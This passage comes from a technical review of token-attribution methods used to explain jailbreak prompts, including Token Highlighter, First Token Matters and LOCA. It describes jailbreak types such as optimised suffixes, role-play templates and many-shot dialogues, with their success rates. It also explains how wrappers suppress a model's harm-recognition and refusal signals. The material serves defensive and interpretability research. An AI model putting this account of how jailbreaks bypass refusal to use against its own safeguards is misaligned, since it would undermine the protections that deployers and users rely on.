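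Grad-ELLM's first place on comprehensiveness should be read with some caution. Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each model and dataset by testing several settings on the same evaluation metrics, but ran IG with 16 steps and otherwise default settings. On one of the two smaller models they tested, Grad-ELLM leads only because of the yes/no question dataset. Without that dataset, its average is about 0.55, below the 0.57 for plain attention weights. Like CAGE, Grad-ELLM also discards negative scores, which is a drawback for jailbreaks.

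The correction removes one bias, but the metrics still involve running the model on text with zeroed embeddings, so the out-of-distribution objection applies here too. On one film-review dataset, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when π was about 0.5 or more. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task at all.

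### Toxic keywords in hate speech

Hate speech is closer to the content of jailbreaks than film reviews are. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) report that on hate speech data, IG often concentrates its scores on a narrow set of explicitly toxic keywords and misses words whose importance depends on context. They fine-tuned three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters as classifiers and compared IG with their own method, DMDIntel. DMDIntel treats the model's hidden states as a sequence in time, fits a linear rule that predicts each state from the one before, and scores each token by how far it moves the state along the rule's main patterns.

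Joshi and colleagues offer thin evidence for the keyword claim. They asked GPT-4.1 to list the important words in each post and compared these lists with each method's top ten. On hateful posts, IG's top ten included 60% to 62% of the listed words, and DMDIntel's included 64% to 65%. IG's score for matching the order of the lists was higher than DMDIntel's on only one of the three models (0.26 against 0.25), equal on another and lower on the third. This is weak support for their argument that IG matched the order better, which would suggest that it finds the most obvious words and misses the rest. In one of their examples, IG on the Qwen model ranks the word "bag" above every slur in the post. Agreement with GPT-4.1 also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since GPT-4.1 had no information about how the classifiers worked.

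A masking test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers replaced the top-ranked tokens with whitespace and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost on hateful posts. A larger loss indicates a better attribution. They also compared against principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation among the hidden states.

| Model | IG | PCA | DMDIntel |
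|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7 | 56.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 51.2 | 44.5 |

Joshi and colleagues write that their method consistently came first or second in this test, but on hateful posts it came last, behind IG, on two of the three models. A map that highlights little besides keywords isn't necessarily wrong, since a classifier may decide mostly on the basis of a few slurs.

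In a jailbreak, the same tendency would raise the scores of the most harmful words in the request, so it is even more important to keep the scores' signs or use a baseline that leaves the request unchanged.

### Using the scores to steer a model

IG gets its most favourable result in *GrAInS*, where the aim was to change a model's behaviour. The target score is a contrast between two whole replies:

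F(x) = log p(preferred reply | x) − log p(dispreferred reply | x)

The method runs IG with only five steps, sums the scores, keeping their signs, and picks the three most positive and the three most negative tokens in each of 50 examples. It replaces each group with the baseline and records how the hidden states at the last token change. It then computes one direction per layer from these changes and adds these directions to the hidden states whenever the model writes a reply.

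Steering with IG raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 34.2% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. The best competing steering method reached 44.6%. The paper chose IG over plain gradients because IG is less affected by saturation and satisfies the axioms.

The paper's comparison of attribution methods, mentioned earlier, shows that IG is useful for steering, but not necessarily that its scores are faithful. The steering procedure needs only a handful of tokens per example and averages over many examples, so it can tolerate errors in the middle of the ranking that would matter for a single jailbreak. In a separate, more relevant check on a Llama and a Qwen model, removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the model's preference for the better reply, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it. The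 signs of the scores were therefore right, at least for the top tokens. The paper warns that the quality of the scores can vary with the model and the baseline.

### Why the rankings disagree

These studies use the name IG for different calculations, so a result for one version is weak evidence about another. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps to explain the logit of one word and took norms, while *GrAInS* used five steps to explain a contrast between two replies and kept the signs.

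Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can also favor different methods, even when both methods describe the model correctly. Suppose a film review contains three damning phrases, any one of which is enough for the model to call the review negative. One method gives all its credit to a single phrase, and another picks out the key word in each of the three. The first does better on sufficiency because keeping only its tokens leaves one complete phrase, which preserves the label, while the second method's key words alone may not be enough to preserve it. The second does better on comprehensiveness because deleting its tokens breaks all three phrases, while deleting the first method's tokens leaves two phrases intact, so the label doesn't change.

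IG's results look somewhat like the first method's. Huang and Chan also ran older tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They removed or restored words in order of their scores and measured how often the predicted label changed. IG did much better than random when words were restored (0.153 against 0.213, lower is better). It was only slightly better than random in the removal test overall (0.245 against 0.231, higher is better), and worse on both film-review datasets. Redundant evidence in the texts would produce this pattern, although Huang and Chan didn't test that explanation. Jailbreak wrappers that repeat the same point could well produce it too, so a deletion test alone may underrate IG on them.

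The Gemma results show that the choice of edit also matters. For these reasons, a method's rank in a general benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular jailbreak. Gradient times input and Fisher Scope each need only one backward pass, so an analyst can include them in the deletion test alongside IG and see which of the three finds the more important tokens.

### An impossibility theorem

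Some doubts would remain even with better benchmarks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on any attribution method that is both complete and linear. Such methods include IG with signed scores and SHAP, a popular method based on a rule economists use for sharing costs.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two claims about the model, for example whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Two rates measure the accuracy of a decision rule: how often it gives "raise" when that is true, and how often it gives "lower" when that is true. Guessing "raise" with probability q, without looking at the scores, gives rates of q and 1 − q, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total if the set of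 models that might have produced them is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Two functions of a single input show why:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g are both 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so completeness forces IG to give the input a score of 1 for both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in the input raises f and lowers g. Nobody could tell the two functions apart from the score. Including more inputs doesn't help if their effects are just added on, because linearity leaves the first input's score at 1. Taking absolute values or norms doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every rule that starts from scores that satisfy completeness.

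Plain gradients would distinguish f from g immediately. They are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they can still fail because they have the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that IG scores are no better than guessing for some models, but it doesn't show that they are useless for most trained models. It is consistent with the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, in which IG beat random rankings every time. Someone who knows more about the model than can be learned from the scores may also still be able to draw conclusions from them. For example, if they knew that the target score was close to linear between the baseline and the prompt, they could use the IG scores to predict the effect of replacing each token with its baseline.

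Completeness also still holds, so the wrapper's total score is exact when the baseline preserves the request. The theorem matters when someone uses the scores to predict what the model would do with a different prompt, such as one with a single phrase reworded. For such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs, which can work better than complicated attribution methods.

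## What has token attribution shown about jailbreak prompts?

In *Token Highlighter*, the main published test of token attribution on jailbreak prompts, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) rank tokens by the length of a plain gradient, not by IG. Their defence weakens the highest-ranked tokens before the model replies. They also tried weakening random tokens, so their results can be read as a deletion test with a random control.

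Studies that apply IG to jailbreak prompts are hard to find. The closest, *First Token Matters*, applied it to harmful requests without a jailbreak wrapper. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simpler gradient methods on small models.

### How Token Highlighter works

Successful jailbreaks often make a model begin its reply by agreeing. Token Highlighter looks for the tokens that most affect the chance of such an opening.

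1. Take a fixed sentence of agreement y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and compute the affirmation loss, −log p(y | x), where x stands for the embeddings of the user's message. A low loss means that the model is likely to agree.
2. Compute the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to each token's embedding. Its length is the token's influence: Influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log p(y | x)‖₂
3. Select the 25% of tokens with the greatest influence.
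4. Multiply the embeddings of those tokens by a number β between 0 and 1, and leave the others alone.
5. Have the model write its reply from the edited embeddings.

Hu and colleagues call step 4 soft removal. They preferred it to deletion because earlier work had found that deleting tokens makes replies to harmless prompts much worse. Steps 1 and 2 take one forward and one backward pass, whereas IG with 50 steps would take about 50 of each.

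Soft removal multiplies a token's embedding by β, which places it at α = β on the straight line that IG follows between a zero baseline and the real embedding. IG normally scales all the tokens together, while Token Highlighter scales a quarter of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The edited prompt therefore lies on the IG path from a baseline in which only the selected tokens have zero embeddings.

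The influence score doesn't measure what this movement does, though. If β is close to 1, the change in log p(y | x) is approximately

−(1 − β) × Σᵢ xᵢ · ∇ᵢ log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the selected tokens. Each term is gradient times input with its sign, which can be small even when the gradient is long. Suppose two tokens both have the embedding (1, 0), and their gradients are (0, 5) and (2, 0). Their influence is 5 and 2, so the first ranks higher. But shrinking the first by 10% changes nothing to a first approximation, while shrinking the second lowers the log-probability of agreement by 0.2. If the second gradient were (−2, 0), shrinking that token would make agreement more likely. With β at 0.3 the approximation is rough, so only an experiment can show whether the selected tokens matter.

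### Highlighted tokens against random tokens

Hu and colleagues used six attack methods to turn each of 100 harmful instructions into jailbreak prompts. They tested Vicuna-7B-V1.5 and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which both derive from the same 2023 model, and set β to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2. A safety classifier, LLaMA-Guard-2, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and unsafe replies counted as successful attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna.

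| Type of attack | No defence | Random tokens shrunk | Highlighted tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string added to the request | 87% | 49% | 14% |
| Prompt evolved by an automated search | 89% | 72% | 1% |
| Rewriting by another model, first method | 48% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewriting by another model, second method | 63% | 55% | 38% |
| Many invented dialogues before the request | 66% | 29% | 0% |
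| Fixed role-play template | 85% | 75% | 5% |
| Average | 73.0% | 55.0% | 14.2% |

Shrinking the highlighted tokens lowered the average ASR by 58.8 points. Shrinking random tokens lowered it by 18.0 points, or 31% as much, so about 41 points of the reduction depend on choosing the right tokens. Shrinking the highlighted tokens lowered ASR more than shrinking random ones for all six attacks. The smallest gap was 17 points, which is probably real because the 95% margin of error on it is about 14 points with 100 prompts in each group. This is decent evidence that gradient length helps identify the tokens a jailbreak depends on, at least in Vicuna.

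The average combines very different results for different attacks. Random edits achieved about half of the reduction for the optimised strings and the invented dialogues, but only an eighth of it for the role-play template. An optimised string may be fragile because the search fitted its tokens to one another, so changing almost any of them breaks the attack. The template seems to keep working after scattered edits but fail when particular words are changed. However, all 100 template prompts use the same template, so this result may not apply to others.

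On LLaMA-2, editing the highlighted tokens cut the average ASR from 11.5% to 1.8%, and editing random tokens cut it to 3.0%, which is 88% of the same reduction. Of the 69 attacks that succeeded without a defence, 50 were optimised strings, whose ASR fell from 50% to 1% after highlighted edits and to 3% after random ones. Across all six attacks, the two kinds of edit differed by 7 harmful replies out of 600. The fall from 11.5% to 1.8% therefore does not by itself show that the method found the critical tokens, because editing almost any tokens would have had a similar effect.

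The random control also has gaps. Hu and colleagues don't list its settings, although it presumably used the same β and the same share of tokens. They give one figure per attack without reporting how much the random sets varied, and they didn't match the random tokens to the highlighted ones by position or word type. Both the highlighted and the random edits could fall on the request, because the method selects from the user's whole message. Blurring the request can prevent a harmful reply by hiding what the user asked for.

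LLaMA-Guard-2's two labels add to this problem, since a refusal, an incoherent reply and a harmless answer to a garbled request can all count as safe. The best evidence that the edits left the model working comes from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions on which GPT-4 compared the model's replies with those of an older model. Vicuna won 77.2% of these comparisons without a defence, 74.3% with random tokens shrunk (a drop of 2.9 points) and 69.8% with highlighted tokens shrunk (a drop of 7.4 points). The larger drop may mean that tokens with long gradients matter more in any prompt. To separate that from a specific effect on refusals, Hu and colleagues would have needed to test harmless requests inside the jailbreak wrappers, the control proposed in the test protocol above.

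### How hard the edit presses

The result is surprisingly sensitive to β. The next table gives Vicuna's average ASR, then its AlpacaEval win rate.

| Share of tokens highlighted | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.2% / 69.8% | 46.3% / 75.1% | 59.7% / 77.2% |
| 50% | 8.0% / 58.8% | 33.5% / 73.3% | 54.5% / 75.7% |
| 75% | 9.7% / 46.4% | 21.0% / 69.1% | 50.7% / 75.6% |

Within each row, the method highlights the same tokens, because it ranks them before it shrinks them. For the role-play template, with 25% of tokens highlighted, the ASR was 88% at β = 0.5, 85% at 0.4 and 5% at 0.3. A tester would have concluded that this attack depended on the highlighted tokens only after lowering β to 0.3. Hu and colleagues report no random control at other values of β, so the results don't show how much of the sudden fall is specific to those tokens.

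Part of the reason may be that shrinking an embedding to 30% of its length doesn't reduce the word's influence to 30%. Both models normalise their vectors before the first layer, which removes most of the effect of length. With the illustrative values used earlier for embedding size and ε, shrinking an embedding to 30% lowers its normalised size in the first layer by only about 1%. The shrinkage acts mainly through the copy of the embedding that the model carries past the layer, where the token's own identity is now smaller relative to what the layer adds. This explanation is derived from the formula, and nobody has tested it on Token Highlighter.

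By contrast, the choice of affirmative sentence hardly mattered. Hu and colleagues tried two others, one only two words long, and Vicuna's ASR stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%. The defence was also fairly robust to attackers who knew how it worked. Attacks designed against it raised the ASR by at most 10 points on Vicuna and 2 on LLaMA-2.

The comparison with rival defences is less reliable. The preprint's text gives an ASR of 24.3% on Vicuna for Gradient Cuff, which it calls the best competing method, but the full results in its appendix give 40.8%. The appendix figure matches the average of the six individual rates listed beside it. The conference version, *Token Highlighter* by Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), repeats 24.3% and omits the individual rates, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Token Highlighter's 14.2% is lower than both figures, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison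 with random tokens.

### What the method highlights

In the examples of optimised strings that Hu and colleagues show, all the highlighted tokens are inside the added string. In their examples of prompts rewritten by another model, the highlighted tokens include parts of the role-play and story, and an instruction to begin the reply with a given phrase of agreement.

That last result is close to circular, because the affirmation loss measures how likely the model is to agree, and the instruction tells it to agree in almost the same words. The instruction's tokens would probably have large gradients even if the model would have answered without them. The few examples are also only illustrations, and Hu and colleagues don't test whether the phrases they single out were needed.

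In harmless prompts, and in harmful requests without a wrapper, the highlighted tokens were punctuation marks or words such as "How", "What" and "Please". The method highlights the top quarter of tokens in every prompt, so a highlighted token isn't a sign that the prompt is a jailbreak. The nouns that make a request harmful did not stand out in these examples. The sentence of agreement seems to depend largely on words that show the user wants an answer.

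### Integrated Gradients on plain harmful requests

*First Token Matters* found a similar pattern with IG. The study compares reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base. For the reasoning models, the target score was

F(x) = z("Okay") − z("Sorry")

where z is the logit of each word as the first token of the output. For the ordinary models, the researchers reversed the sign. They then sorted the tokens of each request into structural ones, such as "Write" or a line break, and harmful ones, which name the dangerous thing.

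They computed two numbers per request. The first is the highest structural-token score divided by the highest harmful-token score. The second is the rank of the highest-scoring harmful token among all tokens. The averages below are split between requests the reasoning model eventually refused and requests it answered harmfully.

| Measure | Model | Refused in the end | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
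| Structural score ÷ harmful score | Ordinary | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Structural score ÷ harmful score | Reasoning | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| Rank of first harmful token | Ordinary | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Rank of first harmful token | Reasoning | 4.38 | 3.72 |

The paper concludes that a reasoning model begins with "Okay" because the instruction to produce something outweighs the harmful content. But the comparison between the two kinds of model has a flaw if the scores keep their signs. Suppose two structural tokens score 3 and −1 towards "Okay", and two harmful tokens score 1 and −2. The ratio is 3/1 = 3. Towards "Sorry", the same tokens score −3, 1, −1 and 2, and the ratio is 1/2. Reversing the target changes the ratio by a factor of six even though the model is the same. Absolute values would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify its baseline or whether its scores are absolute values.

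The ranks are also some evidence against the paper's suggestion that the model does not detect the harmful word at this point. Harmful words ranked higher in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, and highest when a reasoning model's reply was harmful.

Comparing the two columns avoids the problem with the reversed target. The reasoning models' ratio was 3.28 when they went on to refuse and only slightly higher, 3.50, when they didn't. A small difference is expected, because these models start most of their outputs with words like "Okay" even when they later refuse, so the scores explain how the reasoning begins but little about how it ends.

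The first token affects the outcome, however. When the researchers forced the model to begin with the word "Safety", the ASR on another set of harmful requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for one reasoning model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for another. This supports choosing the first token as a target, but it doesn't test the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The paper reports no deletion test for that ranking.

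Another result casts some doubt on whether the finding carries over to jailbreaks. The researchers trained a single artificial embedding that, when placed at the start of the output, keeps the model inclined to refuse. On the first of the two models, it cut the ASR by 94% for plain harmful requests (from 37.3% to 2.2%), but only by 59% for optimised strings (from 62.0% to 25.3%). The researchers think jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. If so, an IG study of plain requests would miss much of what a wrapper does.

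*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) studied the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request. It used IG, SHAP and feature ablation, which masks or removes one token at a time, to find the words that trigger these refusals. Jailbreak studies could also run ablation alongside IG as a check that takes little extra effort, although it would miss redundant phrases.

### Gradient scores in a jailbreak detector

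*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* uses attribution to explain why its detector works. The detector puts an affirmative instruction before each prompt and flags a jailbreak when the most likely first token of the reply has a low probability. The attribution analysis mentioned earlier used plain gradient scores on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. The instruction received a larger share of the attribution for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. The researchers take this to mean that jailbreak text draws the model's attention away from the instruction, so the instruction raises the model's confidence less.

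The way they correct for length weakens this conclusion. If the instruction has m tokens and the prompt has q, the corrected share for one reply token is

(instruction's scores / all scores) × √((m + q)/m)

Suppose every token has the same score, so no token draws attention away from the others. The uncorrected share is m/(m + q), and the corrected share is √(m/(m + q)), which still falls as the prompt gets longer. For a five-token instruction, the corrected share is 0.5 before a 15-token question and 0.2 before a 120-token jailbreak. Wrappers usually make prompts longer, so part of the reported difference may be due to length alone. Multiplying the uncorrected share by (m + q)/m, without the square root, would give 1 in both cases.

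A smaller share of attribution for the instruction also doesn't show whether the wrapper, the request or the formatting markers gained share. The paper cites its result as support for the claim that strings added to a request take over most of the model's attention, but testing that claim would require separate scores for those strings.

The main paper and its appendix on attribution report no deletion test or random control for these scores. They do compare the detector's AUC with and without the instruction. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random jailbreak a more suspicious score than a random harmless prompt, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one attack on Vicuna, adding the instruction raised the AUC from 0.16 to 0.79. The instruction clearly affects the model's confidence, and does so differently for jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

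The effect depends on the model and the attack, though. On a Llama-2 model, four alternative instructions all raised the AUC for the same attack, from 0.887 to between 0.916 and 0.962. For an attack that encodes the request, three of the four lowered the AUC slightly from 0.964. One of the four only told the model to think step by step, and on the first attack it did about as well as the best of the others. An explanation based on the instruction being affirmative would have to account for this result.

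### Dividing credit among larger parts

Some studies divide the prompt into a few parts instead of scoring every token. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) separates the tokens of the harmful request from those of the jailbreak template, and computes how much each set contributes to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Llama-3-70B, the request's tokens had a median contribution near zero in both groups. The template's tokens had a median of about −4 in one group and +2 in the other. This suggests that the template suppresses some safety-related signals inside the model and leaves others active, but a change in those signals need not change the reply.

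JailNewsBench, the 2026 benchmark, instead takes a judge's score of the model's reply and divides it among the instruction, the wrapper and the news article in the prompt. With only three parts, an analyst can test all eight combinations of including or omitting each one and measure how they interact. However, the result can't show which phrase in the wrapper mattered. Judge errors are a particular concern for combinations that leave the model with an incomplete prompt.

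ConceptX, a method from 2025, scores only the words that carry much meaning, by editing them and measuring how much the meaning of the model's reply changes. It therefore needs neither gradients nor a stock phrase of agreement. The measured change would be large if the reply turned from harmful instructions into a refusal, but also if it stayed harmful and switched topic, so a jailbreak study would still need a judge to tell these apart. Scoring only meaningful words makes the output easier to read, and it suits role-play wrappers better than optimised strings, where the tokens that matter may be punctuation or meaningless fragments.

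## Do the highlighted tokens explain what happened inside the model?

A deletion test can show that a phrase mattered, but not how it affected the model. A phrase in a wrapper can raise compliance in at least three ways. It can keep the model from detecting that the request is harmful. It can weaken refusal even though the model still detects the harm. Or it can strengthen the model's tendency to follow instructions until that outweighs the refusal.

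A toy model shows why a heat map can't separate the three. Let h be how strongly the model recognises the harm, g how strongly that recognition leads to refusal, and i the pull towards following instructions. Suppose the log-odds of complying are

s = i − 4hg

For the bare request, all three are 1 and s is −3. Each wrapper below changes one of the three and raises s to 1. If the baseline keeps the request, IG gives each wrapper the same total attribution, 4. The last two columns use the internal quantities h and hg as target scores instead of s.

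| What the wrapper does | Score for s | Score for recognised harm, h | Score for the refusal signal, hg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the harm (h falls to 0) | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Weakens refusal (g falls to 0) | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Strengthens instruction-following (i rises to 5) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A safety team would need to know which row applies, because training the model to detect disguised harm would help with the first wrapper but not the second, where the model had already detected it.

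### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Real models seem to have something like h and hg. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked at harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that the models had refused. At the last token of the user's message, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last formatting token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

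Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first of these positions. They computed a refusal direction the same way at the second position. They then added each direction to the model's hidden states while asking it whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. The harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to agreement, while the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things.

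An analyst could use them as targets for IG:

F_harm(x) = v_harm · h_user(x) and F_refuse(x) = v_refuse · h_last(x)

Here v_harm and v_refuse are the directions, and h_user and h_last are the hidden states at the two positions. Completeness holds for both targets, so the scores would show which tokens lowered each signal. This suggested method is not established.

Researchers have disagreed about which signal jailbreaks suppress. Kumar and Ahuja cite Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, for the view that jailbreaks make the request look less harmful to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks instead lower the refusal signal and leave the harm signal largely intact. Both may be right about different attacks. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the two signals for three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B:

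| Type of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting by another model | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The last column shows that the model detected the harm while writing the harmful text, even where it had failed to detect it in the prompt. A heat map of the prompt for a first-token target can't show this.

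The second row fits poorly with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. In rewritten requests, the refusal signal was present and the model complied anyway. A strong reading on the refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal, and the readings on the two directions suggest how an attack worked but do not prove it. The readings also depend on the layer. The table describes layer 27, but the two directions nearly coincide around layer 12.

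Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that harmful prompts and harmful replies activate both directions together. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also included example refusals for the model to imitate, so we can't tell from the overall drop how much linking the two directions contributed.

### The fewest changes that restore refusal

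That table shows averages for each attack type, and a particular jailbreak may not follow the pattern of its type. Kumar and Ahuja therefore built LOCA, which looks for a small set of internal changes that would have made the model refuse one jailbreak. It compares the jailbreak with the original request, which the model refused.

LOCA describes changes inside the model in terms of "concepts" taken from a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks a layer's hidden states into many directions, only a few of which are active at any token. Each direction is a concept, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it most.

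1. Choose a layer, and match every token of the jailbreak to a token of the original request. The original is usually shorter, so LOCA repeats its tokens until the lengths agree. The formatting tokens after the user's message match one to one.
2. Measure how far the jailbreak's first-token probabilities, p_jail, are from the original's, p_orig, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL = Σₜ p_orig(t) × log(p_orig(t) / p_jail(t)). It is zero when the two are identical.
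3. For every token i and concept direction v, estimate how the divergence would change if the jailbreak's hidden state took the original's value along v: d(i, v) = (∇ᵢKL · v) × ((h_orig − hᵢ) · v)
4. Make the single change with the most negative estimate, and leave everything else in that token's state alone.
5. Recompute the gradients and repeat, up to 20 times.

The estimate in step 3 resembles an IG score with the refused request as the baseline. However, LOCA uses the gradient at the current state instead of a path average, and it recalculates after each change to account for curvature. Across 28,000 changes on Llama, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer.

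| Model | Layer by which refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 9 |

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two methods from 2025, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Yeo and colleagues. Both usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. These older methods average the gradient over all tokens and choose every change at once. LOCA also did worse on Gemma-2 when Kumar and Ahuja modified it to work this way. However, the older methods were designed to find concepts that influence refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to explain single prompts. The sample size for Llama is also unclear, since the text gives 225 eligible pairs and the main chart's caption gives 50 requests.

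The LOCA evaluation counts refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches the first token of the original refusal, which is a weaker test than checking whether the full reply is a refusal. The measure doesn't work for 10% of the Llama pairs, because the replies to the refused original and the successful jailbreak already began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also checked 50 Llama jailbreaks by having the model write full replies after 20 changes. LOCA still left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other two methods at every layer tested, as graded by the HarmBench autograder.

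Surprisingly, matching the tokens at random in step 1 worked about as well as matching them in order, so it apparently doesn't matter which token of the original request supplies the replacement. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of the original's tokens carry the same safety information. If so, LOCA's choice of position in the jailbreak may still be informative, but a change doesn't show that one particular word stood in for another.

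Kumar and Ahuja's case study is a role-play template that puts the model in a privileged mode. At layer 11, two changes restored the refusal. One strengthened a concept active on harmful requests, at the formatting token that names the assistant. The other weakened a concept active after requests to write code, at a punctuation mark in the wrapper. They conclude that the template both weakened the response to harm and made the prompt resemble a harmless coding task. The coding result is the nearest thing in this work to evidence for the instruction-following route, although it comes from one prompt.

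At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five changes and was harder to interpret. Two of the five weakened a concept that is active on full stops in text about chemical companies. The last one strengthened a concept that is active on harmless questions, although one would expect weakening it to bring back a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread this concept. The token positions were more consistent than the concepts, as both tokens from layer 11 were also among the five at layer 3.

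### Checking a heat map against LOCA

Kumar and Ahuja don't compare LOCA with a token heat map, but an analyst could run both on the same jailbreak. For the results to be comparable, IG should use LOCA's divergence as its target and the request with a neutral filler as its baseline. A high positive score then means the token moved the model away from its original refusal.

The layer affects the comparison. On Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens from the user's message at layer 3, but at layer 15 it tended to select the formatting tokens after the message. By then, attention has moved information from the words that first carried it to positions near the end. Almost all of LOCA's selections at layer 15 were also "punctuation", partly because Kumar and Ahuja count every one of those formatting tokens as punctuation. So a heat map that highlights a role-play phrase doesn't contradict LOCA selecting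 a formatting token at layer 15. A fair comparison uses the earliest available layer and compares phrases instead of single tokens, because a full stop can hold information from the sentence before it.

Suppose a heat map highlights 20 of a wrapper's 200 tokens, and LOCA changes six positions in the wrapper. If the two selections were unrelated, they would share 0.6 tokens on average, with only a 1.4% chance of sharing three or more. An overlap of three would therefore support the map. The concepts at those positions would also suggest whether the phrase hid the harm or did something else, which the map doesn't show.

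Little or no overlap would be harder to interpret, because LOCA makes the best single change at each step and doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. Several different sets might restore refusal equally well. One way to check is to replace the full hidden states of the heat map's top six tokens at layer 3 with those from the refused prompt, then do the same for LOCA's six and for six random ones. If only LOCA's tokens restore refusal, the map missed something. If the map's tokens also restore it, the wrapper probably works through more than one phrase.

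Even if changing the model's internal state restores refusal, that doesn't prove the jailbreak worked by making the opposite change. In a middle layer, the formatting token just before the reply may already hold the decision to refuse. Copying that token's state from the refused prompt could restore the decision without showing how the wrapper had prevented it.

### Why one list of dangerous words is unlikely to work

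Kirch and colleagues' study of 35 attack methods suggests that a general blocklist built from the words highlighted in many jailbreaks would miss new kinds of attack.

They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. On attack methods that the probes had seen in training, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. They then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. On the attack left out, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the type of probe, and was often worse than guessing. For the fifth, the Mistral model without safety tuning, it was 74% to 79%.

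Kirch and colleagues also conclude that models encode the features behind jailbreak success non-linearly. A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state a fixed weight and adds up the results. A non-linear probe can also use combinations, such as a signal that predicts success only when another is absent. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because the two kinds of probe differed only modestly in accuracy and the non-linear ones also failed on unseen attacks. The main support comes from using the probes to push the models' internal states towards refusal. The table gives the average share of 100 harmful requests that the five models then answered.

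| Intervention | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0% |
| Guided by a linear probe | 15.2% |
| Guided by a transformer probe (non-linear) | 12.8% |
| Safety fine-tuning, for comparison | 11.8% |
| Guided by a small neural network (non-linear) | 4.8% |

The small network did far better than the linear probe, but the transformer probe, which is also non-linear, did only slightly better than the linear one. The methods also differ in more than linearity, since the linear version adds one fixed shift to every state, while the others adjust the states repeatedly until the probe predicts failure. The test used plain requests without a wrapper, so it shows that the probes found features that affect compliance, but not that jailbreaks work by changing those features.

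The failure to transfer is the more robust finding, and it matters more for a blocklist. A blocklist is an even simpler rule than a linear probe, because each word counts the same wherever it appears. The probes were trained on hidden states rather than words, so the result doesn't prove that different attacks depend on different words. But if a trained classifier with access to the model's internal state can't recognise a new kind of attack, a fixed list of words probably can't either. Defences such as Token Highlighter avoid this problem by ranking the tokens again for each prompt.

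Kirch and colleagues point out that universal features could still exist in a form their probes can't detect. The harmfulness and refusal directions may be partial examples, since Chua and colleagues found them in five model families. Attacks could all act on these two directions and still need very different words.

### A claim of 18 times more stability

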